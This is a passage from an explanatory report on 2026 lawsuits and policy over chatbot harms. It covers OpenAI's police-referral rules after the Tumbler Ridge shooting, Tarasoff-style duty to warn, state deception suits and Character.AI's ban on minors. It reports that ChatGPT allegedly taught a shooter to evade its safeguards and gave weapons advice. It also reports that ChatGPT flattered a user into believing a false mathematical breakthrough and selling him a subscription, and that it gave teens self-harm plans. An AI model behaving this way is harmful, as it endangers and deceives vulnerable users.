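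The summons very probably produced the contact point, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI was creating it at the ministers' request. The looser criteria are harder to attribute to pressure from Ottawa. O'Leary wrote that the work with experts dated to "several months ago", and OpenAI did not tell Global News exactly when the changes took effect. If they came before the shooting, OpenAI had a rule that would have caught the account but had not applied it to old cases. In early March, Solomon then asked OpenAI to review old cases by reassessing whether every message it had flagged in the past year should be referred to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), as Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

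OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes how the company decides when to report users to the police. Software looks for signs of violence in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation, and a small number of cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI says "we notify law enforcement" if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

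That is firmer than OpenAI's August 2025 rule, under which the company "may refer" such a case, as quoted by Futurism. Both versions require the danger to be imminent, so referrals depend heavily on how reviewers interpret that word, which outsiders cannot observe. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI also did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

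### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

In March, the mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter had gravely injured, filed the first suit. She filed it in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. On 29 April, the families of seven victims, including Maya, sued in the United States. They accused OpenAI of failing to alert the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Michigan Public reported that they also claimed GPT-4o had played a crucial role. OpenAI had already announced the looser criteria in February, so these suits cannot have caused that change.

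Days before the April suits, Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Eby later said that OpenAI had walked away from mediation and that this had led to the next suits (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

Thirty people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended calling the RCMP, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the head of that department had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role in such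 choices. The complaint makes the allegation "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs suspect it but cannot yet prove it. Discovery should show who decided, and a jury would probably treat an honest misjudgment more leniently than a decision to protect the company's image.

British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco's federal court on 21 September. It wants the company to pay for the town's recovery, including costs related to rebuilding the school, and an injunction changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The lawsuit also gives the province a way to demand the shooter's chat history, which OpenAI had refused to share, according to the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused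 to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

In its complaint against OpenAI, British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). To win, the province would have to show what the police would have done with the call and why the call would still have mattered eight months later. Lee, in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, a lawyer's analysis from July, says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. US courts also often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services from whoever made those services necessary.

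### The Florida State University shooting

The gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over the shooting, separately from the consumer-protection suit the state filed in June 2026. OpenAI has said it later gave the police relevant chat data, according to Particle News.

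A criminal case would be much harder to win than a civil one. Helping someone commit a crime is generally a crime only if the helper intended the crime to happen, and prosecutors would have to prove that intent beyond reasonable doubt. A language model has no intent that criminal law recognises, so they would need evidence of intent by people at OpenAI. Investigators could still find documents that matter in other cases.

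The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument about knowledge would be much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI's staff had read the conversations.

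The widow, who says ChatGPT helped plan the attack, replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her reply is strongest on the failure to warn, since not reporting a user is hardly expression. Any answers that helped the gunman look more like speech, but speech that assists a crime is not always protected. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. However, the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it meant to help criminals, and OpenAI is very unlikely to concede anything similar.

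### When a company owes a duty to strangers

American courts do not ordinarily require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. Someone who overhears a murder plot on a train and stays silent is usually not liable to the victim's family. The main exceptions apply when the defendant helped create the danger or had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court confirmed that a plaintiff must first establish such an exception. If the plaintiff does, the court then considers whether factors such as foreseeability and the burden on the defendant are reasons to limit the duty.

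The plaintiffs can try to use both exceptions. OpenAI knew things about the Tumbler Ridge shooter that perhaps nobody else knew, and it could cut off her access. It had also set up a process for referring threats, and a company that takes on a protective task can sometimes be liable for doing it carelessly. The plaintiffs can also try to argue that OpenAI helped create the danger, if later news reports are right that ChatGPT taught the shooter to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*) and gave her advice about weapons (Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

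The best argument against a duty based on monitoring is that it would penalize companies that monitor. A rival that never scanned for threats wouldn't know about them and so would have no duty to report them, and OpenAI's lawyers might well advise it to scan less. A court could avoid this by asking what a reasonable chatbot company would have noticed, but it would then have to decide how closely companies should watch everybody's conversations, which seems a better job for a legislature.

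The federal appeals court that covers California held in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) that Section 230 did not bar a claim against the owner of a networking site that allegedly knew two men were using the site to find victims and did not warn members. But in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), it held that a social site owed no duty to a man who died after buying drugs from someone he had met there, because the site's ordinary features had not created the danger. The Tumbler Ridge judge may also have to decide whether California's or British Columbia's law governs deaths in Canada.

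### The comparison with therapists

The closest precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the university's Berkeley hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the patient. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later the patient killed her.

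California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff* (1976) that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else, though telling the police was not enough in that case.

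OpenAI's position in June 2025 was similar in several ways. A person had disclosed violent thoughts in private, staff trained to assess such cases had read them, and someone senior had decided against acting. The shooter had no stronger claim to confidentiality than a patient, and the California court had held that even a patient's confidentiality must yield to the danger to others.

But a therapist has met the patient, knows the patient's name and can ask follow-up questions, while OpenAI's reviewers have a transcript and an account that may carry a false name. A therapist also has perhaps a few dozen patients, all of whom came for treatment. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users who come for recipes, homework and crime novels, and OpenAI has never undertaken to treat any of them.

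The analogy is also harder to apply when the user has not identified a victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. That rule probably would not cover a user who fantasises about shooting people without saying whom, though it might if the user names a school. A Florida appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* in 1991, partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence. Florida has since changed its statutes for mental-health professionals, but they do not mention chatbots.

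The comparison with *Tarasoff* helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs more than the Florida widow, because that case depends on a professional who had assessed the danger. It supports a narrow duty to act on trained reviewers' conclusions, but gives much less support to a duty to find every dangerous user.

### Why rare threats produce many false reports

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than with alerts to parents, because far fewer users plan attacks than think about self-harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are really planning an attack. The software catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. If *b* is the share of users who are planners, *s* the share of planners it catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags, then the proportion of correct flags is:

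s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Here *b* is one in a million, so the software flags 90 planners and about 10,000 other people. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If a company sent every flag straight to the police, officers would visit thousands of people who were not planning violence.

Human review and a stricter threshold can both reduce false reports. Under the table's assumptions, reviewers report to the police 80% of the flagged users who are really planning violence and 1% of those flagged by mistake. The stricter software catches only 50% of people planning violence but wrongly flags only 0.001% of other users.

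| What the company sends to the police | Planners reported | Planners missed | False reports | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 90 | 10 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flags that reviewers confirm | 72 | 28 | About 100 | 42% |
| Every flag from the stricter software | 50 | 50 | About 1,000 | 5% |
| Flags from the stricter software that reviewers confirm | 40 | 60 | About 10 | 80% |

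The results in this example depend mostly on review, which assumes that reviewers can judge 99% of innocent people correctly from text alone. Nobody has published evidence that they can. The last row misses 60 out of 100 planners, though it would look best to a company worried about false accusations.

Before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's software flagged the user and staff read the conversations, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. The arithmetic therefore does not explain what happened. OpenAI later loosened the threshold, accepting more false reports in order to miss fewer people planning violence. It is impossible to tell from one case how many more false reports to expect, because the public knows about the flagged user who killed people but not about flagged users who wrote similar things and did nothing.

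### The privacy objection

A false report can harm people. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that involving the police too quickly can cause distress when officers arrive. Futurism asked how the company would work out where a user lives, and how it would stop someone from impersonating another person and typing threats so that armed police go to that person's home. People who fear a police visit may also stop confiding in the chatbot, including people with violent thoughts whom it might have steered towards help. The dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made much the same argument about patients and therapists.

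Human review answers part of the objection, since a reviewer can recognise a screenplay or a history essay that software has flagged, but it also means that a stranger reads the conversation. A high threshold protects more people's privacy, and OpenAI has moved away from one by loosening its criteria. The company could reduce the harm of borderline reports by giving police only the messages that show the danger, though a short extract might make a novelist's fiction look like a real threat.

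OpenAI staff pressed the company to alert the authorities more often than the 15 to 30 cases it typically refers each year, while its legal team argued for users' privacy, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. So few referrals from a product with hundreds of millions of users suggest a very high threshold, but nobody can say it was too high without knowing how many users were dangerous.

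### Published figures on referrals

In its February letter, OpenAI promised transparency about its reports to law enforcement. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists the number of government requests for user data, but not the number of reports OpenAI has made to law enforcement.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For data other than content, such as account details | 224 | 620 |
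| For content, such as conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

Requests of all kinds rose from 309 to 794. Police may have become more aware after Tumbler Ridge that they can request data, or ChatGPT may have been involved in more investigations. The increase does not show that OpenAI volunteers more information. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests in late 2025.

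For the first half of 2026, the same page reports 126,597 referrals of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about. Whether the company reports a threat of violence depends largely on its own policy. OpenAI (2026) says it may disclose user data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, which permits a report but does not require one.

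Canadian officials and researchers want to replace that discretion with law. On the day of the Ottawa meeting, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* to bring chatbots under a planned online-safety law. The Government of British Columbia has called for reporting thresholds that would apply to every AI company in Canada. In September, Sharma asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). A common threshold would stop a company from gaining users by promising never to call the police. Legislators would still have to decide how many innocent people the threshold may expose to a police visit for each attacker it catches.

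## States sue OpenAI, June to November 2026

Ten US states have sued OpenAI, claiming that the company misled the public about how safe ChatGPT is. Florida sued in June 2026, eight more states in October and Oregon in November. Their claim is broader than that of British Columbia, which sued OpenAI over a single attack. In 2025 attorneys general had mostly pressed chatbot companies by letter. Unlike those letters, a lawsuit can result in penalties, damages and an injunction.

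Oregon's Department of Justice warned companies in *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company* (2024) that the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act already applied to AI. It told anyone who thought AI was "completely unregulated" to "think again!" Oregon sued OpenAI under the act 23 months later.

### From subpoenas to lawsuits

| Date in 2026 | What the states did |
|---|---|
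| 1 June | Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court |
| By 12 June | A coalition of attorneys general demands information from OpenAI |
| July | Florida asks a federal court to return its case to the state court |
| August | Alabama issues its own subpoena to OpenAI |
| September | A federal judge returns Florida's case |
| 28 September | Florida asks for a temporary injunction |
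| 14 October | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sue |
| 17 November | Oregon sues |

An argument over which court should hear Florida's case delayed it for much of the summer. A defendant can move a state lawsuit to federal court if the suit depends on federal law. By July, OpenAI had moved the case to Judge Aileen Cannon's court in Fort Pierce, as Breckenridge reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had tried to prevent this by disavowing any federal claim in its complaint and citing federal statutes only as standards of fair conduct. A federal judge sent the case back in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). The nine later suits are also in state courts, and OpenAI may try to move them too.

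The public knows much less about the multistate inquiry. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that the coalition asked for information on a wide range of topics. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general for details but had received no reply when it published its story, which ABC News carried as *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). The separate subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) covers every version of a document, including drafts and annotated copies. These could reveal more than final versions, since a deleted paragraph or margin note may show that the company considered a safeguard and rejected it.

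The eight states coordinated their October suits and use the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The attorneys general still filed separately. Iowa's Brenna Bird said her state's law lets her act for all Iowans who have been hurt, and Nebraska's Mike Hilgers wanted a Nebraska jury to judge the harm to Nebraska, according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had submitted over 150 bills and most had not had a committee vote.

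### Florida's complaint

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was the first to set out the states' theory. The first paragraph of his office's *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) consists of the words "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. The state then quotes OpenAI's marketing at length, including a LinkedIn post telling parents that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default, and advertisements in which the chatbot helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business.

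Florida cites tests, surveys and deaths to counter these claims. In one test, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers, and ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning followed by detailed, personalised plans for drug use, calorie-restricted diets or self-injury. Several of the state's other figures are not specific to ChatGPT, so OpenAI can fairly ask how its own product performed. The finding that 45% of answers about world events contained errors comes from a study of several AI assistants. A psychiatrist's finding that, 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager spending a month alone in her bedroom also combines results from different products.

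Florida alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering and human-like to keep people talking, because longer conversations supply training data and sell subscriptions. Its most useful example is Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school and whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT also told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. Consumer-protection law was written for losses like a purchase made on false advice. But the state cites no internal document showing that OpenAI intended the flattery to sell subscriptions, so discovery will matter here too.

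Some of Florida's allegations go too far. The state says the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", although OpenAI had begun rolling out age prediction more than four months earlier. That system is a weak safeguard, since it wrongly classes about 12% of minors as adults, but it does exist. West Virginia's attorney general made a similar claim in a news release announcing his suit, saying there were "no guardrails" for conversations about suicide (Carolino, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, 2026). OpenAI can easily disprove that claim, and doing so may distract a jury from the real question of how well the safeguards work.

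Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's safety policies and chose which features went into production. The claim is serious if the state can prove that. However, much of the complaint's section about him recounts quarrels at his earlier companies. Courts usually exclude such evidence when its only purpose is to suggest that a person behaved badly again.

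### Why deception is easier to prove than injury

A deception case depends on what a company told consumers, so a state does not have to show that a chatbot caused anyone's death. In the Raine case, OpenAI can argue that Adam had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, but that would not rebut a charge that the company told parents something untrue.

OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no specific incident in Oregon had led him to sue. A family could not bring a wrongful-death case without a death, but Oregon can base its case on a comparison of OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT for Teens with test results. According to Megaw's *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work* (2026), Common Sense Media found that adult accounts did not reliably switch to teenage protections even when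 testers said they were 13. More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent initially produced no alerts, while accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced some.

OpenAI could use some results from the same tests in its defence. On 201 prompts that called for a crisis or medical resource, ChatGPT offered one 74% of the time and named a crisis hotline 23% of the time, but it encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult 94% of the time. Whether these results make OpenAI's marketing deceptive depends on what the company promised, such as whether it said it would notify parents when a child is in acute distress or whenever a child mentions self-harm.

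The deception theory also largely avoids the two American defences. Section 230 gives OpenAI little protection here because the company wrote its own advertisements. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, so a judge does not have to decide whether a language model's replies are speech. Both defences could become relevant again if a state asks the court to restrict the replies themselves.

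OpenAI's best defense may be that many of its statements are too vague to be false. Courts generally treat broad praise of a product as puffery, which reasonable consumers discount. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" probably qualifies, and a statement that safety is core to OpenAI's mission might too. A claim that alerts will reach parents in certain situations is much easier to test. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' October suits also object to another specific claim, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app.

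A state must usually prove more to collect penalties. In Florida the violation must be wilful, meaning the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. States can use the 2025 warning letters, the earlier lawsuits and OpenAI's own test results to argue that the company should have known.

Deception claims may not make a chatbot safer, because a company can stop deceiving people by changing its advertising instead of the product. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT safe for teenagers, it would remove much of the basis for future claims without protecting any teenager. Worse, a company that expects every safety announcement to be used against it in court might announce less, or describe its safeguards so cautiously that parents learn nothing from them.

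Unfairness claims partly address the problem because they concern what the product does. Florida repeatedly describes ChatGPT's harms in terms that closely follow the federal test for an unfair practice. It also sued for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Negligence and strict liability, however, require proof of causation. The public nuisance claim, which covers conduct that harms the community at large, is also uncertain. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it would not extend nuisance law to the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

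### Children's data

The states' second main claim is that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent. Florida says tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a company to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. ChatGPT's default setting allows OpenAI to train on users' conversations, so what a child confides may become training data.

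This claim depends on what OpenAI knew, not on what ChatGPT said or whether the child came to harm. COPPA applies to a general-audience service when the company has actual knowledge that it is collecting a particular child's data. Florida argues that widespread reporting about young users gave OpenAI that knowledge, but those reports may not be enough to show that OpenAI knew which accounts belonged to children. Florida can try to avoid this problem because it is suing under its own law and uses COPPA only as a standard. OpenAI could reply that a state may not demand more than the federal act does. In *Jones v. Google* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states held that COPPA does not block state-law claims that match its requirements.

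Better age prediction could therefore increase OpenAI's liability. A company that never estimates ages can more easily say it did not know a user was a child, just as a company that never scans for threats can say it knew of none. The states reduce this incentive to avoid estimating ages by also suing over the lack of age checks. For example, Nebraska's suit relies partly on the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Carolino, and Montana's includes claims under state privacy law.

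Florida wants an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from under-13s without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI could comply by asking more users for proof of age, though this would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy. In 2022 the FTC imposed a harsher remedy on the company formerly called Weight Watchers, making it destroy algorithms it had built from children's data. A similar order could force OpenAI to retrain a model at enormous expense, and a court would probably hesitate to issue one over a small fraction of the training data.

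### What the states want, and Oregon's $2.035 billion

The eight October suits seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Oregon wants stronger age checks, parental alerts that work as promised, and clearer information about risks such as emotional dependence and disordered eating. Each demand addresses a defect that the state says it can show.

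Florida's demands are much broader. In September it asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). A deception claim would directly support an order against misleading advertisements, but not one against developing models in California, which would also require a Florida state court to supervise research that affects users everywhere. The request to exclude minors is easier to connect to the evidence, but it would also take away the homework help that most teenagers say they use.

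Oregon is seeking $2.035 billion in damages, and Megaw reports that it also wants civil penalties for each wilful violation. Oregon says it has suffered financial harm and expects further costs, while OPB describes the money as compensation for Oregonians. The complaint puts the number of ChatGPT users in Oregon in the hundreds of thousands. With 500,000 users, the claim would come to about $4,070 each, far more than most people could have spent on subscriptions. Most of the sum must therefore represent other losses, such as spending on public services or harm to health. The state will have to prove those losses and connect them to OpenAI's conduct, which its deception theory does not otherwise require.

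Penalties also grow with the number of violations. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each. Suppose OpenAI published 200 misleading advertisements and 300,000 Floridians saw at least one. The maximum penalty would be $2 million if the court counted each advertisement as a violation, or $3 billion if it counted each person who saw one. A judge can also award much less than the maximum.

Even Oregon's claim is large but not ruinous for OpenAI. ChatGPT was bringing in about $2 billion a month by spring 2026, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), so Oregon is asking for roughly one month's revenue. But Oregon has only about 1.25% of the US population, and the same demand per resident from every state would total about $160 billion. Courts are unlikely to award that much, but the figure helps explain why the number of states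 suing matters more than any single claim.

### OpenAI's defence

In its public defence, OpenAI says it already protects teenagers and is continuing to improve. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company listed its safeguards against self-harm and explicit content, its break reminders and its work with outside experts. The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

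These figures suggest that ordinary teenage use is not the main danger. But an average can fail to reflect the small group who talk to the chatbot for hours. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework can also confide in it, as Adam Raine did. The figures might also leave out minors the system wrongly classified as adults.

Existing safeguards can help OpenAI in court because they are relevant to whether its claims were true and whether an injunction is necessary. But states can also challenge what OpenAI says about those safeguards. Oregon argues that OpenAI misled the public by presenting ChatGPT for Teens, its response to previous complaints, as a solution to earlier gaps.

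OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also said that the company wants policies that apply "to the entire AI industry and not just one company". This is no legal defence to a charge of deception, because a company is responsible for its own advertisements whatever its rivals do. It is a stronger argument about policy. The states say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, so an order against OpenAI would not cover more than half of it, and a teenager who dislikes a time limit on ChatGPT can switch to another chatbot in seconds.

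The suits have not yet clearly changed the product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens 78 days after Florida sued, but it had been adding protections for teenagers since the previous September and was also facing suits from many other plaintiffs. In October and November, it responded to the states with nearly identical statements that listed existing safeguards and promised unspecified new ones.

### Meta's settlement as a model

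Much of the states' approach comes from their case against Meta, according to Bernard and Hendrix. In both cases, the states accused the company of claiming its product was safe, designing it to hold children's attention and collecting their data. The Meta settlement in August 2026, which AP first put at $17 billion and later at $18 billion, gave the states a list of safeguards that a large company had accepted. ChatGPT already has weaker versions of most of them.

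| Term for Facebook and Instagram | Nearest safeguard in ChatGPT | What a settlement could add |
|---|---|---|
| A hard cap on children's daily use | Break reminders | A limit that users cannot dismiss |
| No push notifications in school hours | Quiet hours, if a parent sets them | A default for every teenager |
| Age assurance | Age prediction | A maximum error rate, checked by outsiders |
| Stronger parental controls | Controls and alerts for linked accounts | Protection for teenagers who have not linked an account |
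| Content controls on eating disorders and self-harm | Teenage mode and crisis referrals | A standard for replies in long conversations |

The last of these would be the hardest to enforce. Anyone with a test account can check whether an app shuts off after a set time, but checking how ChatGPT replies to a despairing teenager requires repeated outside testing. A settlement would have to name the tester and guarantee access to the product. The annual independent audits that xAI and X promised Canada's privacy commissioner after the Grok scandal are a better model than a list of features.

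Levy describes Meta's new safety measures as applying to Facebook and Instagram. A daily cap on Instagram might also limit a child's time with Meta AI inside that app, but it would not limit time on a separate chatbot. The settlement did not bind Meta's competitors, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures. It had a commercial reason to do so, since a company that is alone in limiting children's use may lose them to rivals. OpenAI is making much the same argument, though it has not yet accepted any limits.

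Meta's warnings to users did not prevent a verdict against it in New Mexico's earlier case, so a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes may not protect OpenAI. That case also revealed the messages about parental controls, and the states could miss similar evidence against OpenAI if they settle before discovery is complete.

### Investors and insurers

The multistate demand became public only days after OpenAI filed to sell shares. SpaceX gave a figure for Grok's legal risks in its own filing, but a company can disclose a risk without reducing it. In response to the demand, OpenAI promised to cooperate and pointed to its existing age prediction, parental tools and ban on advertising aimed at children, according to ABC News.

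State suits may give a company a stronger financial reason to act than families' suits do, because state suits are harder to insure against. Liability policies often exclude civil penalties and deliberate wrongdoing, and California bars insurers from paying penalties that its attorney general wins under the state's main consumer-protection laws. Insurers began to adopt exclusions for generative AI in 2026, but these matter more for bodily injury claims, which a policy might otherwise have covered.

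No public evidence links a particular safety decision at OpenAI to pressure from an investor or insurer. Such evidence would probably be private, such as a condition in an insurance contract or a question from a bank preparing the share sale. This pressure plausibly makes a settlement more attractive, but there is much less reason to think it led to any safeguard that ChatGPT has today.

### Separate suits and uneven rules

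The objection to ten separate lawsuits is that they could produce ten sets of rules. Juries may disagree about whether the same claim about parental alerts was deceptive. Teenagers in Oregon could then have protections that teenagers in Washington lack. Damages might go to a state's general budget rather than to harmed users, and a company with enough revenue may treat penalties as a cost of doing business.

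The Meta case suggests that states' separate claims can converge, since 47 states accepted one settlement. A chatbot company also has reason to adopt the strictest state's rule everywhere, because running a different product in each state is costly and estimating where users live can introduce errors. That reason is weaker when the rule itself is expensive. Meta threatened to leave New Mexico over age verification, and a state with about two million people has little leverage against that threat.

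An injunction would be legally enforceable, unlike OpenAI's own promises. The October complaints cite a pledge by OpenAI to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which the states say the company never fulfilled. Nobody could force OpenAI to keep that pledge, although a state can now argue that the pledge misled consumers. If a judge orders OpenAI to send working alerts to parents, the company cannot drop them when they become expensive or when a competitor does without them. If the alerts fail, a state can return to court with test results.

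That advantage depends on how precisely the order is written. A command to make ChatGPT "safe" would be almost impossible to enforce, and a detailed list of features could be out of date within a year. The states would do better to seek an order that specifies measurable outcomes, such as the share of minors whom age prediction misses, and requires OpenAI to let someone independent measure them.

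## Character.AI from the ban on minors to the bankruptcy sale, October 2025 to December 2026

The states suing OpenAI want court orders because a company can drop a safeguard that it adopted by choice. Character Technologies adopted an unusually strict safeguard in late 2025, when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s on Character.AI. Neither OpenAI nor Meta had done this with its chatbot. Less than a year later, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy and put the app up for sale, and the states warned that a new owner could let minors back in.

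### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI said that by 25 November it would identify its under-18 users and stop their open-ended conversations with characters. Until then, it limited those conversations to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in steps. It also promised a separate product for minors by the same date, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

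Character Technologies cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons for the ban. Regulators had asked what teenagers might read in a chat and how open-ended chat might affect them even if every content filter worked. The separate model for minors, introduced in December 2024, dealt mainly with the first concern. A lonely 14-year-old could still come to confide only in a character, even one that avoided every forbidden subject.

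To identify minors, the company combined its own age prediction with outside tools, including Persona, which OpenAI also uses. Adults wrongly classed as minors could verify their age. Minors kept their accounts and could still make videos and stories with the characters. In the Stories feature, users pick characters and a premise, then choose between plot turns, which leaves much less room for confiding than free conversation does.

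The change took longer than the company had announced. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, later told the bankruptcy court that the company had restricted minors' chats over several months before ending them, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

Legal pressure very probably contributed to the ban, and the company may well not have acted without it. The company credited regulators, and it gave up users when it badly needed revenue. Since late August, 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children, the FTC had demanded information from Character Technologies, and three more families had sued it, two in Colorado and one in New York (Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). The day before the announcement, US senators had introduced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots. These events came too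 close together to tell which mattered most.

OpenAI and Meta faced some of the same pressure that autumn but chose parental controls, so pressure alone does not explain why Character Technologies went further. Character Technologies faced more lawsuits over minors than either company faced over its chatbot. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that it had also been considering a sale or new funding before the ban. A buyer or investor would want fewer new claims.

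Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, told Bloomberg Government that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company "take responsibility in this manner". Lawyers rarely praise a company they are suing, but Bergman could also count the ban as a success for his own cases.

### The settlements with families

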